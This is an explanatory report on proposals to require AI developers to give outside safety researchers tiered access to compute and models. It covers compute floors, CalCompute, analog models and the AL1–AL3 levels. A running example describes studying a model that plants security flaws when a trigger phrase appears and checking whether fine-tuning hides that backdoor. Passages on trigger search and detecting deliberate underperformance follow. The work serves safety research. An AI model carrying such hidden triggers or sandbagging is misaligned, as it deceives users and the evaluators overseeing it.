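# Requiring AI developers to give outside safety researchers graded access to compute: the proposals and their enforcement on private clusters

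## What would a compute access mandate require?

A compute access mandate would legally require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to let external safety researchers use their computing capacity ("compute"), their models, or both. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known frontier developers, but each law or bill has its own definition of the group. External safety researchers study how models fail, or how to make them safe, without working for the developer. Under graded access, researchers who want to do more with a model must meet stricter conditions.

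As of early December 2026, no known law fully requires AI developers to give outside safety researchers graded access to compute, and no known bill would. The related measures that lawmakers have passed or proposed mostly concern auditors.

### Chips, weights and machine time

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, together with the code that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them as the model processes an enormous body of text. Developers use fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller set of examples, to change how a finished model behaves. Inference is running the model to produce an answer to a prompt.

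AI models run on accelerators, chips built for the purpose, and a cluster is a large number of them wired together to share one job. The simplest unit of compute is the accelerator-hour, one chip for one hour, but how much compute that provides depends on the chip. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives 80 gigabytes of memory for Nvidia's H100 and 141 for its H200, so the same model fits on fewer of the newer chips. A rule that promised researchers 10,000 accelerator-hours without naming the chip would let the developer decide how much compute they actually got. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this problem, though few people have an intuitive sense of the numbers.

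Most outsiders can use a developer's chips only through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the developer's machines and get text back. Developers usually charge per token (a word or a piece of one).

### Why money alone does not buy the experiment

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with enough hardware run a model, alter it and examine its internals. But the hardware is expensive. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from 2024, needs at least eight H100 chips in a compressed form, and twelve at its original precision with the longest inputs. At their early-2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, that would cost $200,000 to $300,000 before servers and electricity. A grant removes this obstacle whether researchers buy or rent the chips, though renting is often easier.

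The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the developer decides what anyone else may do with them. Solaiman and colleagues discuss Llama and two closed models from the same period, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Outsiders can't host either closed model, so there is no hardware cost to calculate for those two.

Funding, compute and model access are separate, and a researcher can have one without the others. Funding pays for salaries and for renting chips on the open market. Compute is time on chips, whatever its source. Model access is permission to do certain things with a particular model. The free API credits that developers often hand out only pay for more of the operations the API already allows, although they look like a mixture of all three.

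Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break model access down further, in terms that are useful for reading any proposal. They distinguish which aspects of a model a developer shares (the weights, the outputs, the training data), with which groups, and in what style. The styles include sampling (entering prompts and reading the answers), inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying. They warn that the list is provisional, since not every aspect supports every style and future models may allow new ones.

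Access to a model can also depend on access to compute. Suppose a developer lets a university team fine-tune the company's best model but keeps the weights on its own systems. The team then has to run the job on the developer's cluster, where it competes for machine time with the company's training runs and paying customers. If the team gets no machine time, the permission is of very little use. The developer could copy the weights to a machine elsewhere, such as in a government laboratory, but it would give up some of the control it wanted when it kept them closed.

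### One experiment, followed through

A researcher might suspect that a closed model writes sound code nearly all the time but inserts a security flaw when the prompt contains a certain phrase. She might want to know whether fine-tuning on clean code removes this hidden behaviour.

She first gives the model several thousand coding prompts, half with the phrase and half without, and counts the flaws in the code it writes. Then she fine-tunes a copy of the model on examples of clean code and repeats the count. Suppose the flaw rate on prompts with the phrase drops from 90% to 1%. This could mean that the behaviour is gone, or that the model has learned to suppress it on prompts that resemble the training examples.

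Most of the researcher's work is finding out whether fine-tuning removed the behaviour or only covered it up. She can reword the phrase that triggered the flaws and see whether they return. She can check whether the internal activity that used to precede a flaw still shows up when the phrase appears. She can also try to bring the behaviour back by training the model on a few bad examples. If it returns much faster than a comparable model that never had it would learn it from the same examples, the fine-tuning probably covered it up.

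One run proves little, so say she uses three sizes of training set with three repeats each, then repeats all of this with irrelevant text as a control, for eighteen runs in total. The size of the closed model is a trade secret, but Llama 3.1 405B can stand in for it. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fully fine-tune that model at 3.25 terabytes, which comes to 41 H100s if memory is the only limit. At a day per run (a guess, for illustration), each run uses 984 accelerator-hours and the full set about 17,700. Methods that train a small add-on and leave the original weights unchanged would use much less compute, but their results would apply more narrowly, because a behaviour that survives an add-on might not survive full fine-tuning.

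An ordinary API account gets her through the baseline. After that it starts to fail her.

The biggest gap is permission to modify the model. Some developers sell fine-tuning through an API. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer can query the result. If the service covers the model the researcher wants to study, she could do a version of the middle step. But the developer chooses the training method and keeps the altered weights, and she can't see the model's internal activity.

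She also lacks machine time, because her account buys tokens, up to a rate limit, but not hours on the cluster to run her own code. She may well need code that no standard service offers, both to examine internal activity and to try to revive the behaviour.

She also needs information that the account does not provide. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide extra layers, such as content filters, that distort a user's picture of the underlying model. If a filter removes flawed code from the output, she will undercount the flaws the model produces. She would also want to know whether the developer has already trained the model against the behaviour, because her "before" measurement would then include the effects of that training.

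Eighteen runs and the tests on each could take months, and models behind an API can change without notice. If the version changes between the baseline and the last measurement, the comparison is invalid. She therefore also needs a fixed copy of the model and a promise that it will stay available until she has finished, and preferably until someone else has repeated the work.

Last, the researcher needs to be free to publish. A developer can block an API user at any time, which is useful against criminals but also lets it cut off a researcher who is about to report a defect. Auditors already face the same pressure. CalMatters, in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, quotes a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the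 companies. If a mandate covered everything else but left publication to the developer's goodwill, the published research would leave out findings that embarrass the developer, or at least nobody could be sure that it didn't.

### Four duties that look alike

Discussions of compute access mandates often conflate four duties: access for auditors, model access for researchers, a reserved share of compute, and contributions to a public cluster. Most of these duties would not let researchers run the fine-tuning experiment, so it is a fair way to tell them apart.

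**Access for auditors.** An auditor checks whether a company meets a standard or keeps a promise. She may have more access than any researcher would, including to internal documents and staff, but somebody else decides what she checks. If no standard mentions hidden behaviours that survive fine-tuning, she has no reason to look for them, and a researcher who wants to look still has no access.

Most of the legislative activity is in this category, but little of it is binding. The frontier-AI statutes of California, New York and Illinois cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the think tank AEI. California has also passed two laws about auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 requires auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to be audited (Moses,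 *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). The European Union's Code of Practice, which asks its signatories to give model evaluators adequate access, is also in this category.

The remaining measures are proposals or pledges. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would have a federal official license and oversee independent verifiers for very large developers, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The bill is pending, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it, possibly without her Republican co-author. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*.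 The accord that several AI executives signed with President Trump in September also covers outside auditors, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it is voluntary.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) goes further, setting out recommendations for compulsory independent testing during training, development and deployment. Wiblin, who supports the plan, says in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that licensed evaluators would get full access to the people and information they need, but that none of the plan is law yet.

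**Model access for researchers** is the duty that fits the example. The developer would have to let qualified outsiders carry out defined operations on a model to pursue their own questions. For anything beyond sampling, it would also have to provide machine time. No known American statute or bill contains this duty.

A drafter would have to decide what the access is for. Some researchers want a frontier model as a tool for writing code or checking arguments, so they need heavy use of the newest version with few refusals. The researcher in the example wants to study the model itself and needs access to its internals. A statute that required only "access" could satisfy the first group and do almost nothing for her.

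**A reserved share of compute.** A compute floor is a legal minimum share of a developer's compute that must go to a stated purpose, here safety research. On its own, a floor does not guarantee outsiders any compute, since the developer's own staff can use the whole share. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, tentatively suggests a floor that developers could meet by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

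The proposal closest to legislation is the Frontier AI Safety Act from Josh Becker, a California state senator. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a duty to dedicate a percentage of research to safety, report the investment publicly and submit to independent verification. KALW doesn't give the percentage, and "research" might mean compute, money or staff. It is also unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced, so it is safer to call it announced. KALW's text says that Becker introduced it, but the headline says that he will, and CalMatters reports that legislators can propose new bills when they return on December 7.

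Under the California recommendations, companies would also report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that part. A cap would not directly give outside researchers any compute, because it limits one use without reserving capacity for another. The quarterly figures could still help them, because a percentage of a developer's compute means little unless they know the total.

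**Contributions to a public cluster.** Developers would pay towards machines that a public body runs and researchers can use. California has a law for such a cluster, CalCompute, but so far it requires only a report. The statute, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, says the report must reach the legislature by January 1, 2027 and cover how to create and operate the cluster and what it would cost the state to build and maintain. The November recommendations add a source of money, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors.

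If CalCompute were operating, it could give the researcher her 17,700 accelerator-hours, enough to run the whole experiment on an open-weight model and learn something useful. She still could not test the closed model she was worried about, because a public cluster would not have that model's weights.

This could change quickly. California's legislators return within days, and Democrats, who have promised to take up AI rules, take control of Congress in January. But according to Wiblin, a California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect only in January 2028. An earlier date would need a two-thirds vote in both houses or a special session.

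## Which proposals would oblige developers to share compute or models?

No known proposal would give the researcher in the hidden-behaviour example everything she needs, but several would provide part of it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wants to reserve a share of each frontier developer's compute for safety work. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, has separately suggested letting the public use any model a developer's own employees can use. Other proposals would require developers to publish small versions of their models, or would have an independent body decide which researchers get access. These ideas come from essays, reports and papers, and most lack details that a bill would need.

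### From budgets to compute

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called on large AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A company could have met this target by hiring more safety staff, without giving outsiders any access to its compute.

The idea of a compute floor came from a different concern, the speed of AI progress. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. About a week later the AI Futures Project published ideas for how the United States could do this alone. Its staff had spent most of a week on them and hoped mainly to start a discussion.

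They suggested four kinds of rule. The simplest is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would set minimum shares of compute for particular uses, including the safety floor. A third, offered as an alternative to those shares, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The most demanding would cap the risk each company may create, as estimated by outside assessors.

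### How the floor would work

Under the floor, a developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making its models more capable. The percentages are examples, and the group expects regulators to adjust them.

Any rule that slows frontier research leaves a company with chips it can't use for their main purpose. Using a large share of them to serve customers brings in revenue, which makes the rule easier for companies to accept. Safety research can use much of the rest, because some of it needs a lot of compute for experiments or for monitoring models as they run. A high enough minimum share for either use would by itself slow capability research. The AI Futures Project recommends both because it thinks the combination balances feasibility and safety.

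A developer could get around the customer share by selling model time to a friendly firm, which would use it to produce training data and send the data back. The group would therefore bar developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data.

The safety share poses a harder problem because a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, also makes it a better product. A regulator knows less than the company does and would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. The group proposes "transparent safety compute", which companies could use only if they published the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

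But a company worried about leaks might keep its production code out of these experiments, so the research would reveal less about the models it sells. The group is unsure how much publication to require. It would start with a floor of about 5%, low enough that little harm would follow even if companies spent all of it on capability work. Regulators would then adjust the publication rules until the compute yielded useful safety research without too much capability progress, before raising the floor to about 25%.

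The group also wants the government and companies to run pilots now, with 5% to 20% of compute. It thinks a safety-compute pilot would do more direct good than a pilot of any of its other proposals.

The AI Futures Project credits the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the safety floor. It doesn't specify which parts came from him, so the 25% figure may not be his.

### A floor that outsiders might never use

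Donating to external safety nonprofits would be optional. A developer could comply without admitting any outsiders if its staff used the whole 25% for their own published research. Outsiders could read the code and results, which has some value, but the company would still choose the research questions. The researcher in the example would have to hope that someone on its staff shared her suspicion.

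Most companies would probably keep the compute rather than donate it. Their own safety teams know the models best, and the findings would help their products even after publication. Donation might appeal to a company that had run out of good internal projects or didn't want to publish the code behind its experiments. It is unclear whether the publication rule would also bind a nonprofit that received the compute.

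Even a small donated share of a large developer's compute would matter to outside researchers, if they could use it on the right model. A hypothetical developer with 100,000 accelerators has about 876 million accelerator-hours a year. Five percent of that is roughly 44 million hours, enough to run the eighteen-run experiment almost 2,500 times.

The AI Futures Project's proposal doesn't specify whether donated compute means time on the developer's own cluster, cloud credits or chips somewhere else, and it gives recipients no right to use the developer's closed models. A nonprofit with ten million donated hours and no access to closed weights would be in much the same position as a user of CalCompute, the public cluster that California is considering. The group also doesn't define who counts as an external safety nonprofit, so a developer could perhaps donate to one that it had set up itself.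 It doesn't define "frontier AI companies" by size or spending either. The group assumes that the federal government would enforce the rules, though it thinks state governments or an agreement between companies might be enough for some of them.

The group considers another version competitive with its first choice, though it would help outsiders even less. Auditors would check that a company used the compute for safety research, and would estimate how much any capability insights from that work improved its main models. The company could presumably keep both the compute and the results to itself.

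### The modelled effect on capabilities

The AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), to estimate how the floor would affect AI progress. The model predicts when AI systems will reach milestones ranging from the full automation of coding to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The group assumed that the rules take effect when companies reach the coding milestone it calls Automated Coder. From then on, 70% of compute serves customers, 25% goes to transparent safety research and 5% goes to capability research, including training, experiments and running AIs as researchers. The group also assumed that the safety research advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute spent on capability research would. Companies therefore progress as if they were spending 10% of their compute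 on capabilities, the same as if the only rule were that at least 90% must serve customers.

The effective share for capabilities depends heavily on the size of the side effect. A side effect of five points out of 25 means that an hour of published safety research advances capabilities a fifth as much as an hour of capability research. The group gives no measurement to support that ratio. The effective share would be 5% if the side effect were zero and 30% if companies spent all their safety compute on capability research under another name.

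Under the AI Futures Project's assumptions, its floor slows progress, but most of the extra time comes while AIs are still relatively weak. The nine-month rule would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later. The group considers the floor's timing a drawback because it most wants to slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AIs are capable enough to help with safety research.

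All of this depends on uncertain forecasts. The group's members give median dates for Automated Coder ranging from 2027 to 2030. What happens after that depends heavily on how quickly AIs' research judgement improves with more training compute, which is hard to predict.

The group also concludes that purely domestic rules could gain a year or so at most. It puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. If American companies halted completely, it thinks Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up, since much of their progress comes from learning from American models and algorithms.

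The modelling also doesn't estimate what the 25% would do for safety, because it tracks capabilities. Anyone arguing for outside access would need other evidence that more safety compute would make models safer, and that outsiders would find problems a developer's own staff had missed.

The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, was more interested in the cap on risk. He wrote that a minimum share for safety "also appeals", but that it would be hard to define what counts. The AI Futures Project also thinks a well-run cap would be best. But a cap depends on assessors' judgement, and a hostile government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked. With a minimum share, officials would apply the same percentages to every company, which leaves less room to single one out.

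### Letting anyone run the experiments

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* would give outsiders far more access, but only as part of an international agreement. The United States and China would regulate frontier AI together under what the group calls total research transparency. A METR staff member explains in Planned Obsolescence that anyone could see more or less everything that a company's AI researchers can see, and run any experiment that those researchers can run, including fine-tuning. The weights would stay hidden, even from the company's own researchers, and customer data would stay private.

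That would give the researcher in the example nearly everything she needed. She could fine-tune the model she was worried about and find out how the company had trained it, without having to explain in advance why she wanted to know.

The METR writer, who had just finished a report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, describes how much harder the work is without such a rule. The evaluators had to tie every question to that risk beforehand, so they could not make open-ended requests such as "describe your training process in detail". The companies' lawyers and communications staff then reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them.

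If anyone in the world may use a company's cluster, someone has to ration the machine time, and the account in Planned Obsolescence doesn't explain how. The writer admires the idea but calls it "a very tall order", because it would destroy much valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China. The AI Futures Project is wary of the idea for a purely American regime, so the minimum it proposes for domestic rules requires publication only of safety research.

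### Equal access for the public

Kokotajlo's much simpler equal-access rule would require a developer to let the public use, through an API, any model that any of its employees can use. He wants to prevent a company from secretly using AI to build better and better AI and gaining too much power that way. Outside safety researchers would get access along with everyone else.

For the researcher in the example, this would mean an ordinary API account on the company's newest system, which would be enough only for her baseline measurements. The rule also sets no price or rate limit, so a company could technically comply while charging more than almost anyone could pay.

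Safeguards are a bigger difficulty. Employees often use versions of a model with fewer refusals and filters than the public gets. Access would not really be equal unless the rule covered those versions, and then anybody with an account could use them to do harm.

The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule might close the same gap without forcing companies to release anything. A company that couldn't yet use a new model for its own AI research would still want to sell it, so the public would probably get it first.

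### Equal access for a chosen few

Cleo Nardo, who writes about AI safety, made the narrower argument in July 2026 that safety researchers, auditors and others working in the public interest should have models nearly as good as the ones developers use internally. She would consider the gap in model access closed if these outsiders would rather work 20% faster than have the same access as developers' own staff.

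Nardo mostly has in mind outsiders who use AI to speed up their own work. She illustrates the effect of delay with figures from the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In one scenario for February 2029, the best internal models speed up software research 84-fold. Outsiders whose models are three months behind get a ninefold speed-up, and those six months behind get a bit more than threefold. Nardo expects these figures to overstate the gap, because AI speeds up much of outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. The figures are also as uncertain as the forecasts they come from. But if progress becomes nearly that fast, a delay that hardly matters today would leave outsiders far behind.

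Nardo considers ten remedies and isn't really satisfied with any of them, mostly because a developer could back out when it mattered most. She prefers persuading the developers' employees. But managers might break promises to sympathetic staff, and this approach doesn't help a group gathering evidence of a developer's recklessness.

She would also lobby policymakers, which could lead to a legal duty to provide access. She would present access as a matter of checks and balances, because otherwise developers might pick outsiders who are too friendly or too weak to challenge them. She worries that a developer can always refuse access by citing the risk of misuse, which outsiders can't easily disprove. The government might also block access.

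If each company published an access policy, outsiders could at least see any backsliding, though companies might settle on a bad policy and stick to it. If a researcher drafted a template policy for them, it might commit them to less than they would have given anyway. Nardo also likes the idea of an organisation that negotiates on behalf of outsiders, but it would need talented people who already have other important work.

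Senior employees at the developers told her that the best option was for outsiders to improve their security in advance. She is sceptical because the obstacle keeps changing. She had expected security to decide who got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model, but Anthropic chose organisations responsible for critical software, and export controls later became an obstacle too.

She thinks the longest-lasting remedy would be for outsiders to buy a data centre and rent it to a developer on condition that they got its best internal models. This reverses a compute mandate, since the outsiders would supply compute to the developer. It would be very expensive, and useless if the government banned the developer from sharing the models.

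Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, has suggested letting outsiders work inside companies as "pseudo-employees" without equity. Nardo likes this too, but thinks there would be few places and companies would insist on strict confidentiality agreements. She is less keen on withholding useful research to bargain for access, because developers may not want the research enough to grant access in return. She ranks Kokotajlo's rule last. She thinks it would probably be an improvement, but that it is much harder to achieve than access for selected outsiders and that public access increases the risk of misuse.

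### Small copies of large models

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring any developer that releases a frontier model to publish the weights of an "analog", a much smaller model with a similar architecture and the same training data. The developer would train the analog to imitate the larger model, a process called distillation. Because everyone could use the analog, nobody would have to decide which researchers get access.

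Under this proposal, the analog would have between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters (individual weights) as the original. The developer would publish it within one to three months of the main release, under a permissive open-source licence, with documentation and training scripts or an equivalent. Penalties could include fines and a temporary ban on new releases. The scheme would be voluntary in its first year and compulsory after that.

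The scheme only works if what researchers learn from a small model also holds for a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment close to this report's example, run by their co-author Oozeer and other researchers. Oozeer's team started with a small model that misbehaved whenever its input contained a trigger. They found a steering vector (a pattern added to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour) that almost eliminated the misbehaviour. They then translated the vector for use in two larger models, where the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%.

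This is encouraging, but the larger models were only about three and six times the size of the small one. In a second experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues cite, the largest increase in size was about eightfold. Under their rule, the frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Researchers might also find nothing wrong with the analog because the hidden behaviour arose in a later stage of the large model's training. The analog would be good for developing methods, but somebody would still have to try them on the frontier model.

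The cost estimate looks optimistic too. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost about $93,000, including 7,400 hours of chip time, or around 0.1% of a frontier model's training budget. But they accept that scaling laws suggest training cost rises in proportion to size if the data stay the same, which would put an analog at between 0.5% and 5% of the original's cost. They expect the developer to save money by reusing data and infrastructure from the main training run, but the developer would still have to process all that data again. Even at 5%, developers might prefer publishing an analog to opening up the original.

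The duty begins when a developer releases a model, so it would not cover models used only internally and would not help with the gap that worries Nardo.

### Taking the choice away from developers

All of these proposals either make something available to everyone or let developers influence who gets access. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, instead proposes that an independent body choose who gets access.

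The report examined six developers' access programmes and found that the companies could favour research that suited their own priorities or posed less of a commercial threat. Anthropic, for instance, offered model access to ten researchers through a US government pilot, but only for projects related to climate change, which excluded research on its own model, Claude. The report also describes an impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI improved their chances of getting into its programmes.

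Under Harrington and Vermeulen's plan, the independent body would vet researchers and hand out subsidised API access. It could also authorise deeper access to models, internal data and documentation, including for unreleased models. Researchers would work through a special API or another controlled environment. The body could be an existing public institution, such as the US National Science Foundation, or an industry-funded organisation.

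The plan could start as voluntary, but some developers had been reluctant to give even the UK government's AI Safety Institute early access to models, so Harrington and Vermeulen thought a legal mandate might be necessary. They pointed to Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. A platform can refuse only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A law on the EU model would be much stronger than an earlier proposal for a review board, which would have let developers overrule the board's recommendations.

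For the researcher in the example, this is probably the most useful of the domestic proposals. She could apply to fine-tune a closed model, and the developer couldn't refuse on the grounds that it disliked her research question. But she might not get enough machine time, because the plan offers subsidised use of an API without setting a number of accelerator-hours or a share of the developer's cluster. It also leaves open how deep each researcher's access should go, which a later scheme of access levels (AL1 to AL3) is an attempt to define.

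### Waiting for a threshold

The mildest plan comes from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, which published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* in August 2026 as another response to the July letter. The institute would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous and set risk thresholds for them. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff to other work. That work could be making AI safer or helping society withstand its effects, but it could also be serving customers or developing new applications.

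IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, to draft guidelines for this, covering how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring and controlling AI. But the institute doesn't think current risks justify carrying out such a plan, and it isn't asking companies or the government to commit to one. The plan sets no percentage and reserves nothing for outside researchers. A company that crossed a threshold could move all its freed compute to paying customers and still follow the plan.

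Under IFP's plan, CAISI could sign contracts with frontier companies to subsidize compute for their alignment teams, the staff who work on making models behave as intended. Public money would pay for safety compute inside the companies, whereas the AI Futures Project would make the companies set it aside at their own expense. IFP also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute, but opposes requiring this by law. Without those figures, outsiders would have no way to tell whether a company had reallocated any compute.

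| Proposal | Who must comply | What they owe | To whom | How much | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others' 2023 demand | Large AI companies and public funders, by appeal only | Spending on safety and ethical use | No particular group | At least a third of AI research budgets | Any share of compute, any role for outsiders |
| AI Futures Project's safety-compute floor | US frontier companies | Published safety research or donated compute | The public for results, safety nonprofits for donations | About 5% of compute at first, later perhaps 25% | Which companies, which nonprofits, what form donations take, access to closed models |
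| Total research transparency, as Planned Obsolescence describes it | AI companies under a US–China agreement | Sight of research and permission to run experiments | Everyone | Nearly everything except weights and customer data | Who supplies and rations machine time |
| Kokotajlo's equal-access rule | AI developers | API access | The public | Every model that employees can use | Price, rate limits, safeguards |
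| Nardo's access parity | AI developers, mainly through persuasion | Models close to the best internal ones | Safety researchers, auditors and similar groups | A remaining gap worth less than a 20% gain in speed | Which groups come first, how to make access last |
| Upadhyay and colleagues' analog models | Developers that release frontier models | A small open-weight model with documentation | Everyone | 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, within one to three months | How to test findings on the original, models that stay internal |
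| Harrington and Vermeulen's mediated access | Developers of closed models, if lawmakers adopt a mandate | Model access, data and subsidised API use | Researchers whom an independent body approves | No fixed amount | Machine time, depth of access, who runs the body |
| IFP's threshold plan | Nobody, since it relies on guidelines and incentives | A shift of compute and staff after a company crosses a risk threshold | Customers, safety research or wider resilience | No fixed amount | The thresholds, the incentives, any role for outsiders |

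## How would access be divided into tiers, and who would qualify?

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, that could determine how deep each researcher's access goes under Harrington and Vermeulen's plan. The levels are meant for outside evaluators who check whether a new model could, for example, help somebody carry out a cyberattack. A scheme for safety researchers could reuse most of these definitions but would have to add compute, because none of the levels includes any.

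### Three levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time to study it separately, because an evaluator can have plenty of one and little of another.

Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs. The developer may also give her much more than an ordinary account offers, including copies of the model saved earlier in training, the model's written reasoning, and a safeguard-reduced version with few or no refusals and filters. With grey-box access, she can also fine-tune the model on her own data and see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token. White-box access also lets her read and change activations (the numbers a model computes between prompt and answer), compute gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect a score, and fine-tune the model towards a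 score she has designed herself.

The information covers the training data, the set-up of the finished product, the developer's own tests and its safeguards. A developer can disclose more or less about each. For its own tests, for example, it might only confirm that the results don't contradict the evaluator's findings, or it might describe its methods or hand over full reports and transcripts.

Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but can't design new ones or repeat those that failed. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week.

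| Level | Model access | Information | Time | What it helps evaluators catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and outputs, written reasoning, safeguard-reduced versions, filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Obvious vulnerabilities, and refusals that look like inability |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning on any data, log-probabilities, sampling settings, filter responses | AL1 plus tool configurations and descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Abilities that only fine-tuning brings out, and weak points in safeguards |
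| AL3 | AL2 plus activations, gradients, custom training scores, the filters themselves | AL2 plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Hidden behaviours and deliberate underperformance that prompting misses |

An evaluator can miss a real danger (a false negative) or report one that doesn't exist (a false positive). Deeper model access mostly reduces false negatives. More time reduces both errors, because she can repeat a surprising result before reporting it.

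Access to log-probabilities is a small extra permission that can save an evaluator a lot of sampling. Suppose a model writes a particular flawed line in one answer out of 1,000. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing the line at least once. With log-probabilities, she can calculate the line's probability directly, but only if she already knows which line to look for.

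More of one kind of access can't always make up for a lack of another. Charnock and colleagues point out that even an evaluator with the full training data would find it very hard to detect a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) by prompting.

AL1 would apply to a minor update, AL2 to a release with a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the jump is larger still or the decision to release depends on the results. The levels are meant as an interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice. They depend on the model, but a scheme for researchers would also have to consider the person and the study, since a researcher may need the internals of an old and fairly harmless model.

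Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 today, but AL3 is more speculative. As far as they could tell in January 2026, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence that these methods find more comes from open-weight models. They worked from public reports, and developers may have given more access in private.

The lack of compute matters more to a researcher who wants to do the fine-tuning that AL2 permits than to an evaluator who has a month to run a set of prompts.

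### What prompting alone can miss

In 2024 Stephen Casper and co-authors argued that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) summarise part of the case in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Auditors can try only a limited number of prompts, and their own assumptions shape the ones they write. They may also mistake the cause of a flaw because they don't know how the developer built the system. For example, they might blame a phrase in their prompt for a flaw that comes from hidden instructions the developer added.

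The hidden-behaviour example shows how serious the limit on prompts is. The researcher suspects a particular phrase, so she can test it through an ordinary account, but an auditor with no phrase in mind would have to search for the trigger. If the trigger is three tokens long and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible phrases, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 32 years. Real searches are more efficient, and a real trigger may be an ordinary phrase that someone finds by chance. With white-box access, the auditor can use gradients to estimate which changes to a prompt would make flawed code more likely, and so move towards the trigger instead of guessing.

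Black-box testing, which uses only a model's prompts and outputs, can still be useful. Bucknall and Trager's *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023) reports one researcher's view that plenty of easy and worthwhile work of this kind remained. Casper's argument is strongest against an auditor who concludes that a model has no problems because prompting revealed none.

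### What researchers need

Bucknall and Trager studied what access different kinds of safety research require. They collected 66 papers, starting with safety work that five AI companies and research groups had published since 2020 and adding papers that cited it. They recorded what each team had done with its models, then interviewed 12 researchers.

In 26 of their 37 papers, company researchers studied models that their own organisations had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers relied on such internal access. Ten used open models, five used an API and two used a mixture.

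The sample leans towards the research that developers choose to do, and a count of published papers can't include projects that researchers gave up. The interviews provide some evidence about those projects. Seven of the 12 researchers, all of them academics, said that access often decides whether a project happens. One described a project on how models respond to fine-tuning that was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune a model. The largest open models were too expensive and complicated to use instead.

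Eight of the 12 complained about missing information. Bucknall and Trager describe a writer who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had such training.

The access researchers need differs a lot between fields. Behavioural testing mostly requires large-scale automated prompting, preferably with some fine-tuning. Alignment work depends heavily on fine-tuning, which almost three-quarters of the alignment papers used. Robustness research, which studies how well models cope with attacks and unfamiliar inputs, also uses fine-tuning and often gradients. Interpretability research, which studies how a model produces its answers, requires the most access because researchers have to both read and change the model's internals.

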